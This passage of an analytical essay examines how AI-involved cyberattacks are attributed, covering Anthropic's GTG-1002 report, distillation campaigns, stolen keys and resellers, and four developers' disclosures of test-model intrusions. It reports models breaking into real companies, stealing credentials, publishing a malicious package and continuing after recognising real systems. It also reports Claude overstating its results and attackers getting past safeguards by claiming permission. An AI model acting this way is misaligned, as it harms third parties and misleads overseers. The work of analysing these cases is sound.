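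Reasoning text is also easy to fake. An operator who writes an agent's instructions might tell it to reason as though it were acting alone. A company that holds the log could replace the text with a plausible substitute written by any capable model. The reasoning is therefore most useful where it matches something outside the transcript. For example, Hugging Face found in its own records that the agents opened five datasets connected with the tests, which fits what the agents said they were looking for.

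### How far a clean record should move the odds

An autonomous-looking record is evidence of autonomy only to the extent that a directed attack would be unlikely to leave one. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the record if the attack was autonomous ÷ chance of the record if someone directed it)

Suppose investigators start with a 20% chance that the attack was autonomous rather than directed, or odds of 1:4, because most intrusions have a person behind them. Suppose also, for simplicity, that an autonomous attack always leaves an autonomous-looking record, while a directed attack leaves one 5% of the time. Such a record is then twenty times as likely if the attack was autonomous, so finding one changes the odds to 20:4, or 5:1. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for the Hugging Face case.

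| Chance that a directed attack leaves an autonomous-looking record | Odds are multiplied by | Odds of autonomy afterwards | Probability of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1:2 | 33% |
| 5% | 20 | 5:1 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 50:1 | 98% |

The percentage in the first column has to cover every way the record could mislead. Suppose a careful study of the transcripts shows that an operator could have hidden an order from the agents' reasoning only 0.5% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that the company would hand over a record with the order missing, whether through deceit, a reset or a careless selection, the total is about 5.5%, which lowers the odds from 50:1 to about 4.5:1. More transcripts from the same company will not help much, because they share the same weakness. Seven hundred agents giving similar reasons are not independent sources when they ran on two models, read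 one message board and left their records with one company.

A second record from someone else can help far more. If a directed attack would also leave that record looking autonomous only 5% of the time, and its errors were unrelated to those in the developer's record, the two together would move the odds from 1:4 to 100:1. An outside review of the developer's own records mainly reduces the chance that someone has misread them, so it does not count as a second record. Such a review can also reveal omissions, as when the comparison of the board with the transcripts showed how much OpenAI's first selection had left out.

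Nobody knows the true percentages, and they would change. If governments began to excuse attacks that looked autonomous, operators would have more reason to make directed attacks look that way, and directed attacks would be more likely to leave such a record. The starting odds are also open to dispute. A government that distrusts both the developer and the accused state might start at 1:100. The record that moved the first investigators to 5:1 would move this government only to 1:5, so it would still think direction much more likely. Even the 0.5% record would move it only to 2:1.

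## Anthropic's attribution of an espionage campaign to a Chinese state group

OpenAI's records concerned agents it was running itself. When the attacker is a customer, the developer has the usage log but may know the customer only as an account, so it needs other evidence to identify who is behind the account. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic's threat intelligence team on 13 November 2025, describes a spying operation run through Claude Code and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for anyone it catches abusing AI.

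Security companies have published threat-intelligence reports like this for years, so that defenders can recognise a group when it returns. They often work from what intruders leave on victims' machines, as Mandiant did with Unit 61398. An AI developer works from the attacker's requests and may catch an attack before the victim notices. It also sees many attackers at once, though it can only report the misuse it detects. Between March 2025 and March 2026 Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse, and summarised what each had been doing.

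### What the logs could show

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

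The operators had built a program that split each attack into small jobs and passed them to several copies of Claude. An operator entered a target, and the program had Claude scan it. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

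People stepped in at a few points to approve the move from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic estimates that people made four to six critical decisions per campaign.

The Hugging Face transcripts contained nothing like these approvals, because the agents there had no user to talk to. A log can't prove that a person typed each approval, since a script could have sent it. But someone outside the model chose the targets, so the log is good evidence that the model didn't start the campaign on its own.

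Anthropic's logs are weaker evidence of what the campaign achieved. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have credentials that did not work, so a log entry in which it reports a break-in may record a failed attempt. Anthropic does not explain how it confirmed the successful intrusions. The obvious way would be to ask the victims to check their own systems for matching traces.

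### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work independently, based on the operation's tempo, request volume and activity patterns, but it publishes no calculation. The shorter post applies the same percentage to the whole campaign, which is a larger claim. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part (CyberScoop, *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). That work would not appear in the usage log unless the builders had used Claude for it.

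The percentage also depends on what is counted. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In another, Claude takes two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and the operator takes five to twenty minutes. In both examples, the operator accounts for between 1% and 14% of the time but makes close to 100% of the decisions to go ahead.

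The speed of the requests shows that software was sending them, but not how much the model was deciding for itself, since an ordinary scanning program also works faster than a person can type. Anthropic's shorter post first gave the peak as thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Outside experts doubted the figure. Dan Tentler, a security specialist quoted in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), did not believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Ars Technica also questioned the value of the automation when so few attacks succeeded. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but asked how often people had intervened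 and how reliable the model's output had been. The Hugging Face intrusion has since weakened Tentler's general objection, because agents there worked for days without human direction. It does not confirm the figure for GTG-1002, which used earlier models.

A person chose the targets whether Claude did 60% of the work or 90%, so the exact share hardly affects who was responsible. It matters more for guessing what kind of group this was. Klein thought the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people. The more of it Claude did, the fewer people and the less money the group needed, and the weaker the campaign's scale is as evidence that a state was behind it.

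### From an account to a ministry

The full report stated that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, without giving reasons or a level of confidence. Only the shorter post said that Anthropic assessed this "with high confidence", a phrase that Fortune (2025) repeated the next day. The phrase showed readers that the attribution was a judgment and how sure the company was of it, but the post did not explain why the company was sure or whether it used "high confidence" in the same sense as American intelligence agencies.

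Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons, and said there was other evidence he could not divulge.

| Reason for blaming China | What is not public | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups | Which servers, habits and groups | Different attackers can rent the same servers and copy methods from public reports |
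| The targets fit the goals of China's Ministry of State Security | The names of the targets | Other governments, and some criminals, want the same data |
| The group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off | The request times and the time zone | Any office in the same time zone, or an attacker keeping false hours |
| Activity seemed to stop on a Chinese holiday | Which holiday | Chance, or a team elsewhere that observes the same holiday |

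The working hours, the holiday and the choice of targets could all come from the usage log. Together they suggest people with regular jobs in or near China, but they do not distinguish a ministry from a private contractor, whose staff would keep the same hours.

The office hours are also hard to reconcile with the estimate of how much of the work Claude did. If Claude needed only a few minutes of human attention every few hours, the operators could have left it running overnight much of the time. Either Claude needed more human help than the estimate suggests, or the group was in no hurry.

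The link to the state therefore depends mainly on the overlaps with earlier groups. To find them, an analyst has to compare the addresses and methods in the developer's records with those that other investigators have collected from earlier victims. Anthropic has not said what kind of overlap it found. A shared private server that only one group has ever used could justify high confidence, but a shared relay that anyone can rent would be weak evidence.

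Even a convincing overlap would leave the word "state-sponsored" vague. The operators might be ministry officers, employees of a hired company, or hackers whom officials encourage. Under the tests international lawyers use, China would clearly be responsible for the acts of its own officers but might not be for those of the others.

### The dispute over published proof

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise and left outsiders little to validate. Without indicators, defenders could not search their own networks for the group. Beaumont thought that existing defences would probably detect the group's tools, most of which anyone can download. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), he suspected that Anthropic had left the indicators out to avoid criticism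 on this point. Anthropic did not answer the outlet's request for technical information. Another researcher, Daniel Card, dismissed the report as marketing.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that the choice of Claude was odd, because Chinese state hackers have their own models and a large American developer was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. The choice could also be a reason to doubt that a state was involved, or to suspect a false flag operation. But the operators may have just thought Claude was better at the work. Anthropic has since reported that a group with apparent links to the Russian state used Claude for espionage, which makes the choice look less strange, although that case also relies on Anthropic's attribution.

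Klein responded to the critics by saying that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with whom it had information-sharing agreements. It did not want to make them public. There are good reasons to withhold such evidence, though they may not have been Anthropic's. A group can learn from a published list of addresses which of its servers investigators know about. Details of the targets can expose victims who spoke in confidence. Publishing the prompts that got past Claude's safeguards would help other attackers. If a government contributed evidence, Anthropic might not be free to release it.

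These reasons to withhold some of the evidence had probably weakened by November. Anthropic had banned the accounts and notified affected organisations about seven weeks earlier, so publishing a list of addresses would have revealed little unless someone was still watching the servers. Anthropic could also have asked an outside firm to check the overlaps and publish its opinion, much as OpenAI later did with CrowdStrike. Private sharing lets some experts find mistakes, which gives Anthropic a reason to be careful. But the public learns little from those experts' silence, because sharing agreements may prevent them from disagreeing openly.

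Others repeated the attribution without stating a level of confidence. In late November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) invited Anthropic to testify and, based on the company's report, described the group as state-sponsored. On a disclosure form for the December hearing, Graham (2025), who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, called the campaign "CCP-sponsored", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. A form has little room for degrees of confidence, but the phrase is more specific than the report's wording.

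Malpedia's *GTG-1002*, an entry in a malware reference database, describes an eighteen-month campaign focused on military and energy data. Neither detail is in Anthropic's report. An analyst who later finds the attribution in all these places could easily mistake them for independent sources.

### Later reports: wording and traces

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains more evidence that others can test. Several of its case studies list indicators, including the internet addresses that attackers connected from. The report also accuses Chinese AI companies of copying Claude through false accounts. It calls GTG-1002 a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign, which is weaker than "high confidence". But the report uses "suspected" for state-linked groups in general, so this may be loose wording rather than a retreat.

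Anthropic says its attribution of a group it calls GTG-20006 is "consistent with" public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) explains that Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government has tied to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. One of the operators spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz", and the targets were mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

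"Consistent with" is a weak phrase, because evidence can be consistent with several suspects. But this case is easier to check than GTG-1002, which Anthropic did not publicly connect to any named group. Here Anthropic only had to match its customer to a known group, which others had already tied to a state. Microsoft had also described the group's method of attacking hotel Wi-Fi guests in July 2026, so readers can compare the two companies' accounts.

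Anthropic was more cautious about another set of Chinese-speaking operators, GTG-10007, and named no state sponsor. They targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several countries, and collected material that matched state intelligence priorities, which might well have led an outsider to infer state sponsorship. Anthropic says that the operators probably lived in Changsha, that two were undergraduates, and that one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. It also found that their hands-on break-ins were concentrated on victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign espionage unit.

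Anthropic does not explain how it learned about the interviews. Someone who uses one assistant for everything might leave a job application in the same log as an attack, and that log could identify the person better than any server address. The case study has no indicators section, so outsiders cannot test this attribution either.

Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to a French advertising agency, LKM Company, but could not confirm which clients had commissioned the articles and found no evidence that a government had directed them. In another case, it connected a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic to a Russian influence organisation. That investigation began with a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, whose reporting helped independently confirm who was involved.

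In its November 2025 report, Anthropic described GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated, which suggested a state group. In the September report, however, Anthropic writes that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation. Klein's stated reasons for blaming China did not include the group's skill, so the attribution may still hold, but the earlier description is now weaker evidence for it.

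Google can compare more kinds of records than Anthropic can because it develops the Gemini models, runs a cloud service and owns Mandiant, whose investigators work on victims' networks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, covers the misuse of Gemini and of other companies' AI tools.

In a separate case, Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Google disrupted the infrastructure of a Chinese espionage group, notified the victims it had identified and released indicators of compromise. So a company can accuse a Chinese group and still publish technical traces of its activity. Google had less to lose by listing the servers, though, because it had already disrupted them.

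### Prompt logs from attackers' own machines

Coding agents such as Claude Code leave a log of prompts on the user's computer, so people other than the developer may also hold an attacker's instructions. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes what Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network equipment company Cisco, learned from a collection of these logs found on attackers' machines. The attackers had used Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Gemini, among others. Some were writing malware, some were scaling up criminal operations, and many were looking for software flaws.

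These logs do not depend on which cases a developer chooses to publish, and they can show an attacker moving from one model to another. Talos saw one attacker give up on a model with safeguards and finish the task on an uncensored version. The developer of the first model would have seen only the abandoned attempt.

Talos's findings make part of Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 more believable. Talos found that most attackers got past safeguards without any sophisticated trick, often just by telling the model they had permission. GTG-1002's story about testing defences was a more elaborate version of this. Some refusals also came too late. One model objected to helping an operator who was flooding websites with traffic, but he already had the tools.

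Talos and Anthropic disagree about how much skill attackers still need. Anthropic wrote in its September report that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Talos found that what people could do with AI depended largely on their existing skills. Novices ended up with tools of limited use that they could not improve, while experts built far better ones. If Talos is right, the quality of an attack is still some evidence about who was behind it. Neither sample is representative, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and Talos could study only people who had left their logs where researchers could find them, which competent spies would try to avoid.

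A log from an attacker's machine would be most useful when compared with the developer's log, because the same requests should appear in both and a mismatch could reveal missing or altered entries in either. If investigators seized a GTG-1002 operator's computer, they could use its log to check Anthropic's estimate of how much Claude did, and other files might show who employed the operator. On its own, the local log is easier to fake, because whoever controls the machine can edit it or plant a false one. Investigators would also have to show that the machine belonged to the operator.

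## Fraudulent accounts, resellers and stolen keys

To trace an account in a usage log to a person, an investigator has to find out who registered the account and who was using it at the time. Attackers can hide either fact, and ordinary businesses that resell access to models can unintentionally hide both.

### Stolen keys and false names

Each request that software sends to a model over the internet includes an access key, a string of characters that identifies the account to bill. The provider treats whoever holds the key as the customer, so it logs a thief's requests under the victim's name, as the freelance programmer's requests were logged under the Toronto studio's.

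Anthropic describes one such case in its September 2026 report. Criminals whom it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid, took a company's AI keys from that company's software suppliers. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anyone going by the account name alone would have blamed the company whose key was stolen.

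When a key is stolen, the account no longer identifies the person using it, but other evidence may survive. The rightful owner can list the requests its own programs sent, and the thief must have sent the rest. The content of the requests also helped in this case, because one operator, who went by "frkoo", carried on building an online shop for stolen payment cards, with a web address that imitated that of the French national police. The customers and payments of such a shop leave a trail that a stolen key does not.

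Internet addresses are less reliable. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google's investigators studied an attacker who worked from inside a victim's cloud account, so the traffic came from legitimate addresses. The investigators also found a server managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. When thieves collect keys on this scale, the person who uses a key may not be the one who stole it.

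A false registration breaks the link between an account and a legal identity. The name and email address don't identify the operator, and a stolen payment card leads only to another victim. A virtual card may be more useful, because its issuer should know who put money on it. More often, investigators can link accounts to each other before they can identify anyone. Accounts that connect through the same relays and behave alike probably have one operator, so a mistake on one of them can expose the rest. But the operator may be a dealer who sells accounts to anyone, and finding the dealer does not identify the user.

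### Resellers and front companies

A reseller sends many customers' requests through one account. Anthropic describes an account with a randomly generated email address that was used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Over a few days, it exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude. An investigator who assumed a single user would have attributed all this activity to one person. Anthropic traced the logins to relays it already associated with a banned group of accounts, and concluded that the account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had produced the whole application in about an hour.

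The reseller may hold the missing records, including its customers' logins, payments and conversations. Anthropic says such resellers often save conversations without telling users, and some sell them to AI companies. Several copies may therefore exist, but a business that breaks developers' rules has little reason to show them to an investigator, and it may be in a country where no court will force it to.

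A developer's logs can contain requests from people who never chose to use its model. Anthropic says that the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers. The requests from DeepSeek included some from an IT operator working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry, and these contained live credentials for a government database. The operator probably thought they were using DeepSeek, but an analyst who did not know about the relay could have taken them for a Russian official using Claude, or for a hacker who had broken into the agency.

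A front company can pass an account check because it exists and pays its bills. Investigators still need to connect it to its owner, and can look for directors, staff, bank accounts or servers that the two share. Anthropic says that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, ran a reseller through a shell company that does not disclose the relationship, but Anthropic does not explain how it connected them. It notes that the reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and infers that MiniMax wanted the conversations for training. But an ordinary reseller might offer the same models if its customers could buy Chinese models directly and needed help only with American ones.

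### The campaign Anthropic attributes to Alibaba

Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax were all collecting answers for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. A developer puts questions to a capable "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to give similar answers. The student acquires some of the teacher's ability at much lower cost. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) acknowledges that leading developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The company objects when competitors do it to its models covertly and without permission. Those competitors particularly want the teacher's reasoning text, because a student can learn from it how to reach an answer.

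In September, Anthropic attributed the largest such campaign it had measured to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company that develops the Qwen models. It counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. More than 3,500 fraudulent accounts were in use when traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Reports often cite that account figure alongside the 151 million total, but the campaign used more accounts overall. The first of its two main pools contained nearly 5,000.

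Anthropic says every request carried the same fixed prompt, which made Claude write out its reasoning. This shared prompt allowed the company to treat the activity as one coordinated effort, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). When Anthropic banned the first pool, the traffic quickly moved to the second, which also suggests a single customer.

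Neither clue points to Alibaba in particular. The accounts could not identify the company either, since some also carried requests from DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi. The content of the requests may have identified Alibaba. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its internal systems for building models, and engineers doing such work often paste in code and file names that reveal their employer. This is a guess, because Anthropic claims high confidence without saying what identified the company. Anthropic also says that Claude's answers helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Usage logs don't show what customers do with the answers, so that claim needs either evidence from elsewhere or requests in which the operators described their plans.

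Anthropic had given different figures in a letter to two US senators on 10 June, counting 28.8 million exchanges from 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Kundu, 2026, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*). If both totals are right, at least 122 million exchanges took place between 6 June and the end of July, and the daily average rose from about 640,000 to about 2.2 million. Alibaba may have stepped up the campaign, or Anthropic may have later recognised more of the earlier traffic as Alibaba's. Anthropic did not reconcile the figures in its September report. Outsiders cannot reconcile them either, because the size of a campaign depends on which requests the developer assigns to it.

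The accusers also differ on the role of the Chinese state. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the US government accused China of the copying in April. Kundu reports that Anthropic's letter called the Chinese government complicit. An advisory published on 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), claimed only that the government was likely aware. Awareness is well below direction on the scale of state involvement that Lin describes.

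The advisory gives Anthropic's claim some support, because it too accuses Alibaba of distilling Claude. But it places that activity in late 2025, so it does not confirm the campaign of May to July 2026. It lists the models each company copied but does not show how the agencies know. It also includes GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, which is hard to reconcile with the release dates, since DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. Later updates to the two DeepSeek models might explain this, but the advisory does not mention any.

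Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) on 25 June. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, who said that the accusations were meant to hold back China's technology and that distillation was a common technique. His argument is about whether distillation is wrong and does not address whether Alibaba did it. Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese company that Anthropic accused in September of buying transcripts of Claude's conversations. Reuters' story on the September accusations, as The Straits Times carried it, includes no response from any of the companies.

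Anthropic is both the victim and the developer here, so outsiders have no second set of records to compare with its own. Other developers could supply one, and the three agencies recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare what they see. If OpenAI or Google found the same fixed prompt arriving through the same relays, that would strengthen the case for a single campaign, though it might not identify the customer.

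Legal proceedings can produce another kind of evidence. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination, in a lawsuit he had filed, that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. That admission is stronger evidence than any account log could provide.

### How Microsoft named people behind Storm-2139

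Microsoft used a lawsuit to look for unidentified people who had misused the OpenAI models it offers through its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network, which the company calls Storm-2139, that gathered customers' credentials from public sources and used them to enter their accounts. The network then altered the models' safeguards and resold access to people who made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The people who made the images were therefore using accounts that belonged to customers whose credentials had been taken.

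In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified defendants in a federal court in Virginia. The court let it seize a website that the network depended on. When the filings became public in January, members discussed the case on channels that Microsoft was watching and speculated about who the defendants were. Someone posted anonymously that a member known as "Fiz" had leaked his own first name on code-sharing sites, and another post linked to a LinkedIn profile. Some members published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, who then received emails in which suspected members blamed one another.

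In February 2025, Microsoft named four people in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had identified two more people, in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* still lists "Does 4-10" alongside the four named people.

The published evidence would not be enough to identify anyone. A member who blames "Drago" may be protecting himself, and anyone can post a link to a stranger's profile. The LinkedIn page that Microsoft reproduced had no followers or posts, and listed an associate's degree from 2006 to 2026. Microsoft presumably had more evidence, since it attributes the names to its wider investigation, but a complaint contains accusations that a court has not yet tested.

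The lawsuit was useful because the members knew each other's aliases and had reason to fear being singled out for blame. Employees of a state agency or a large company would be less likely to write to the other side's lawyers. The seizure also depended on an American court having jurisdiction over the website.

### What identity checks catch

Developers can try to prevent the problem by finding out who their customers are. Anthropic can now require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale or use from China, Russia or Iran, where it does not offer its service. It bans accounts that fail. The check therefore depends on Anthropic noticing the account first.

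The agencies' advisory suggests looking for signs such as use around the clock with no idle periods, and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, as listed in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Some campaigns would be much easier to spot this way than others. The figures in Anthropic's report give the following average numbers of exchanges per account.

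| Company Anthropic accuses | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 850 |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 273 | 770,609 in ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | About 6 |

Six requests a day is modest use for an office worker. The accounts may also have carried other customers' traffic, which would raise the figures, and a few accounts may have been much busier than the average. Still, an operator with enough accounts can keep the usage of each one low, so the developer has to notice what the accounts have in common.

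Identity checks work best against accounts with invented names, because whoever runs them then needs a real person's documents for each one. They do little against a stolen key, since the key's rightful owner would pass the check. A front company can produce genuine papers, and a reseller can pay people to lend their names. A check may still give an investigator someone to question, even if that person knows little.

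Operators can also return after a ban. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts of a platform that was giving virologists covert access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Anthropic does not say whether those identities had to pass a check.

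Anthropic also gives no figures for honest customers who failed a check or gave up. The people most likely to do either are those without accepted documents and those with good reason to keep their names away from their conversations, such as dissidents. The rule about countries excludes many more. When Anthropic reviewed a month of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It worried about a few of the others because the work could also help to make a weapon. Knowing the scientists' identities would not have removed that worry, but it might have helped Anthropic decide which of them to serve.

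The cost to business is also unclear. Banning fraudulent accounts may cost little, because a stolen card brings in no lasting revenue. According to the advisory, Chinese companies also save money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and an AI developer may lose money on subscriptions used that heavily. But checking every new customer would drive some to competitors that ask fewer questions. An AI developer that checks only suspicious accounts avoids most of this loss, but doesn't learn who holds the others.

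The agencies also recommend giving suspected accounts subtly worse answers, or moving them to a weaker model, without telling the users. A fraudulent user who doesn't notice the change has no reason to switch accounts, so investigators can watch for longer. But a wrongly suspected customer would get poor answers without knowing why, and would have no reason to object. A request for identification at least gives that customer a chance to show they are legitimate.

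## How four developers disclosed intrusions by their own models

Anthropic's accusations against GTG-1002 and Alibaba concerned other people's use of its models. A developer is in a more awkward position when the intruder is a model it was testing, because the company holding the transcript is then also the suspect. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that models under test had entered other organisations' systems.

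### How each case came out

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted the others. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun two days later, of 141,006 test runs. The company found six runs in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The tests involved Irregular, a security firm that several developers hire. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open.

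In four of the runs, the fictional company that Claude had to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude broke into the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live customer or business records. It recognised that the system was real and carried on. In another run, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude took and used. An investigator there would have found malicious software from a new account with a free email address, which looks like the work of an ordinary criminal, and only the transcript tied it to a test.

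Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular says it notified the developers concerned in late July, so Anthropic's review probably brought the other two cases to light. Neither Meta nor Google announced its case unprompted. Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company, after the news site The Information reported it (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had carried out three intrusions, after a story in the Wall Street Journal (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

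| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the intrusion | 11–13 July | April onwards | Not stated | May |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion; OpenAI recognised its own agents on 20 July | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | Irregular, which told Meta | Irregular says it told the developers in late July |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July | 5 August | 18 September |
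| Days from intrusion to disclosure | 8 from its end | 91 to 120 from the earliest | Unknown | 110 to 140 |
| Days from finding out to disclosure | 1 | 6 | Unknown | About 50 |
| What prompted it | Hugging Face's disclosure, then an internal alert | OpenAI's disclosure | A press report | A press report |
| Cause named | Its own models, which escaped through an unknown software flaw while trying to pass a test | Internet access left open by mistake, which led Claude to treat real systems as part of the test | A misconfiguration by Irregular | The same fault at Irregular; Gemini took real sites for part of the test |
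| Outsiders who saw the records | METR and Redwood Research; CrowdStrike checked key findings | METR, whose review was under way by early October | None announced | None announced |

Of the four developers, OpenAI disclosed its models' intrusion soonest after learning of it, but it gave little detail at first. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasts OpenAI's update of 28 July with the 23-page report Hugging Face had just published. OpenAI published its full report four weeks later.

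Google told the affected companies and, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*, the authorities, but did not think it needed to tell the public. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google's reason was that its safety checks had worked as intended, because Gemini stopped each time before doing further damage. Before stopping, Gemini had guessed one company's password and used credentials it found online to enter two others. Google has published no transcript showing when or why Gemini stopped.

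### Reasons to blame someone else

None of the four companies blamed a foreign state or a customer, and any blame they shifted went to the contractor. Meta attributed the open connection to Irregular alone, and Google said its partner had changed its testing. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as though it alone were responsible. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures, which suggests the fault was shared.

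The four cases are only a weak test of whether developers can be trusted to name the right culprit, because the table includes only companies that disclosed intrusions by their own models. If a developer had successfully blamed a customer for its own model's attack, the case would appear among its threat reports. The four cases suggest that developers are more tempted to stay silent than to blame someone else, because silence requires no invented evidence and gives no accused party a reason to investigate.

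Developers still have motives to make a false accusation. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's choice to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits from any misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI would have had a better defence if a foreign spy had hijacked the agents, though it would still have had to explain how the spy got in. Its defence would have been better still if a customer had ordered the attack, since the customer could be sued too.

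A developer that plans to sell shares to the public has a similar reason. Investors may treat an attack by a foreign state as bad luck, but a model that breaks into companies unprompted is a fault in the product. That fault could delay releases and bring further lawsuits. But misleading investors about the cause of an incident creates a new legal risk, partly for the company's executives.

Governments also have more reason to restrict developers if a runaway model caused the incident, and to protect them if a rival state did. President Trump rejected limits on AI in September, saying he worried more about losing the American lead over China. An administration with that priority might well be quick to accept that China was responsible. American developers also compete with Chinese companies and already accuse them of other things, so one more accusation would surprise few people. RTTNews,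 for example, mentions OpenAI's charge that DeepSeek trained its models on OpenAI's output.

There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer falsely blaming a state for an intrusion by its own model. This is only modest reassurance, because developers have been investigating such intrusions for a short time and a successful lie would not be documented as one.

### What could expose a false accusation

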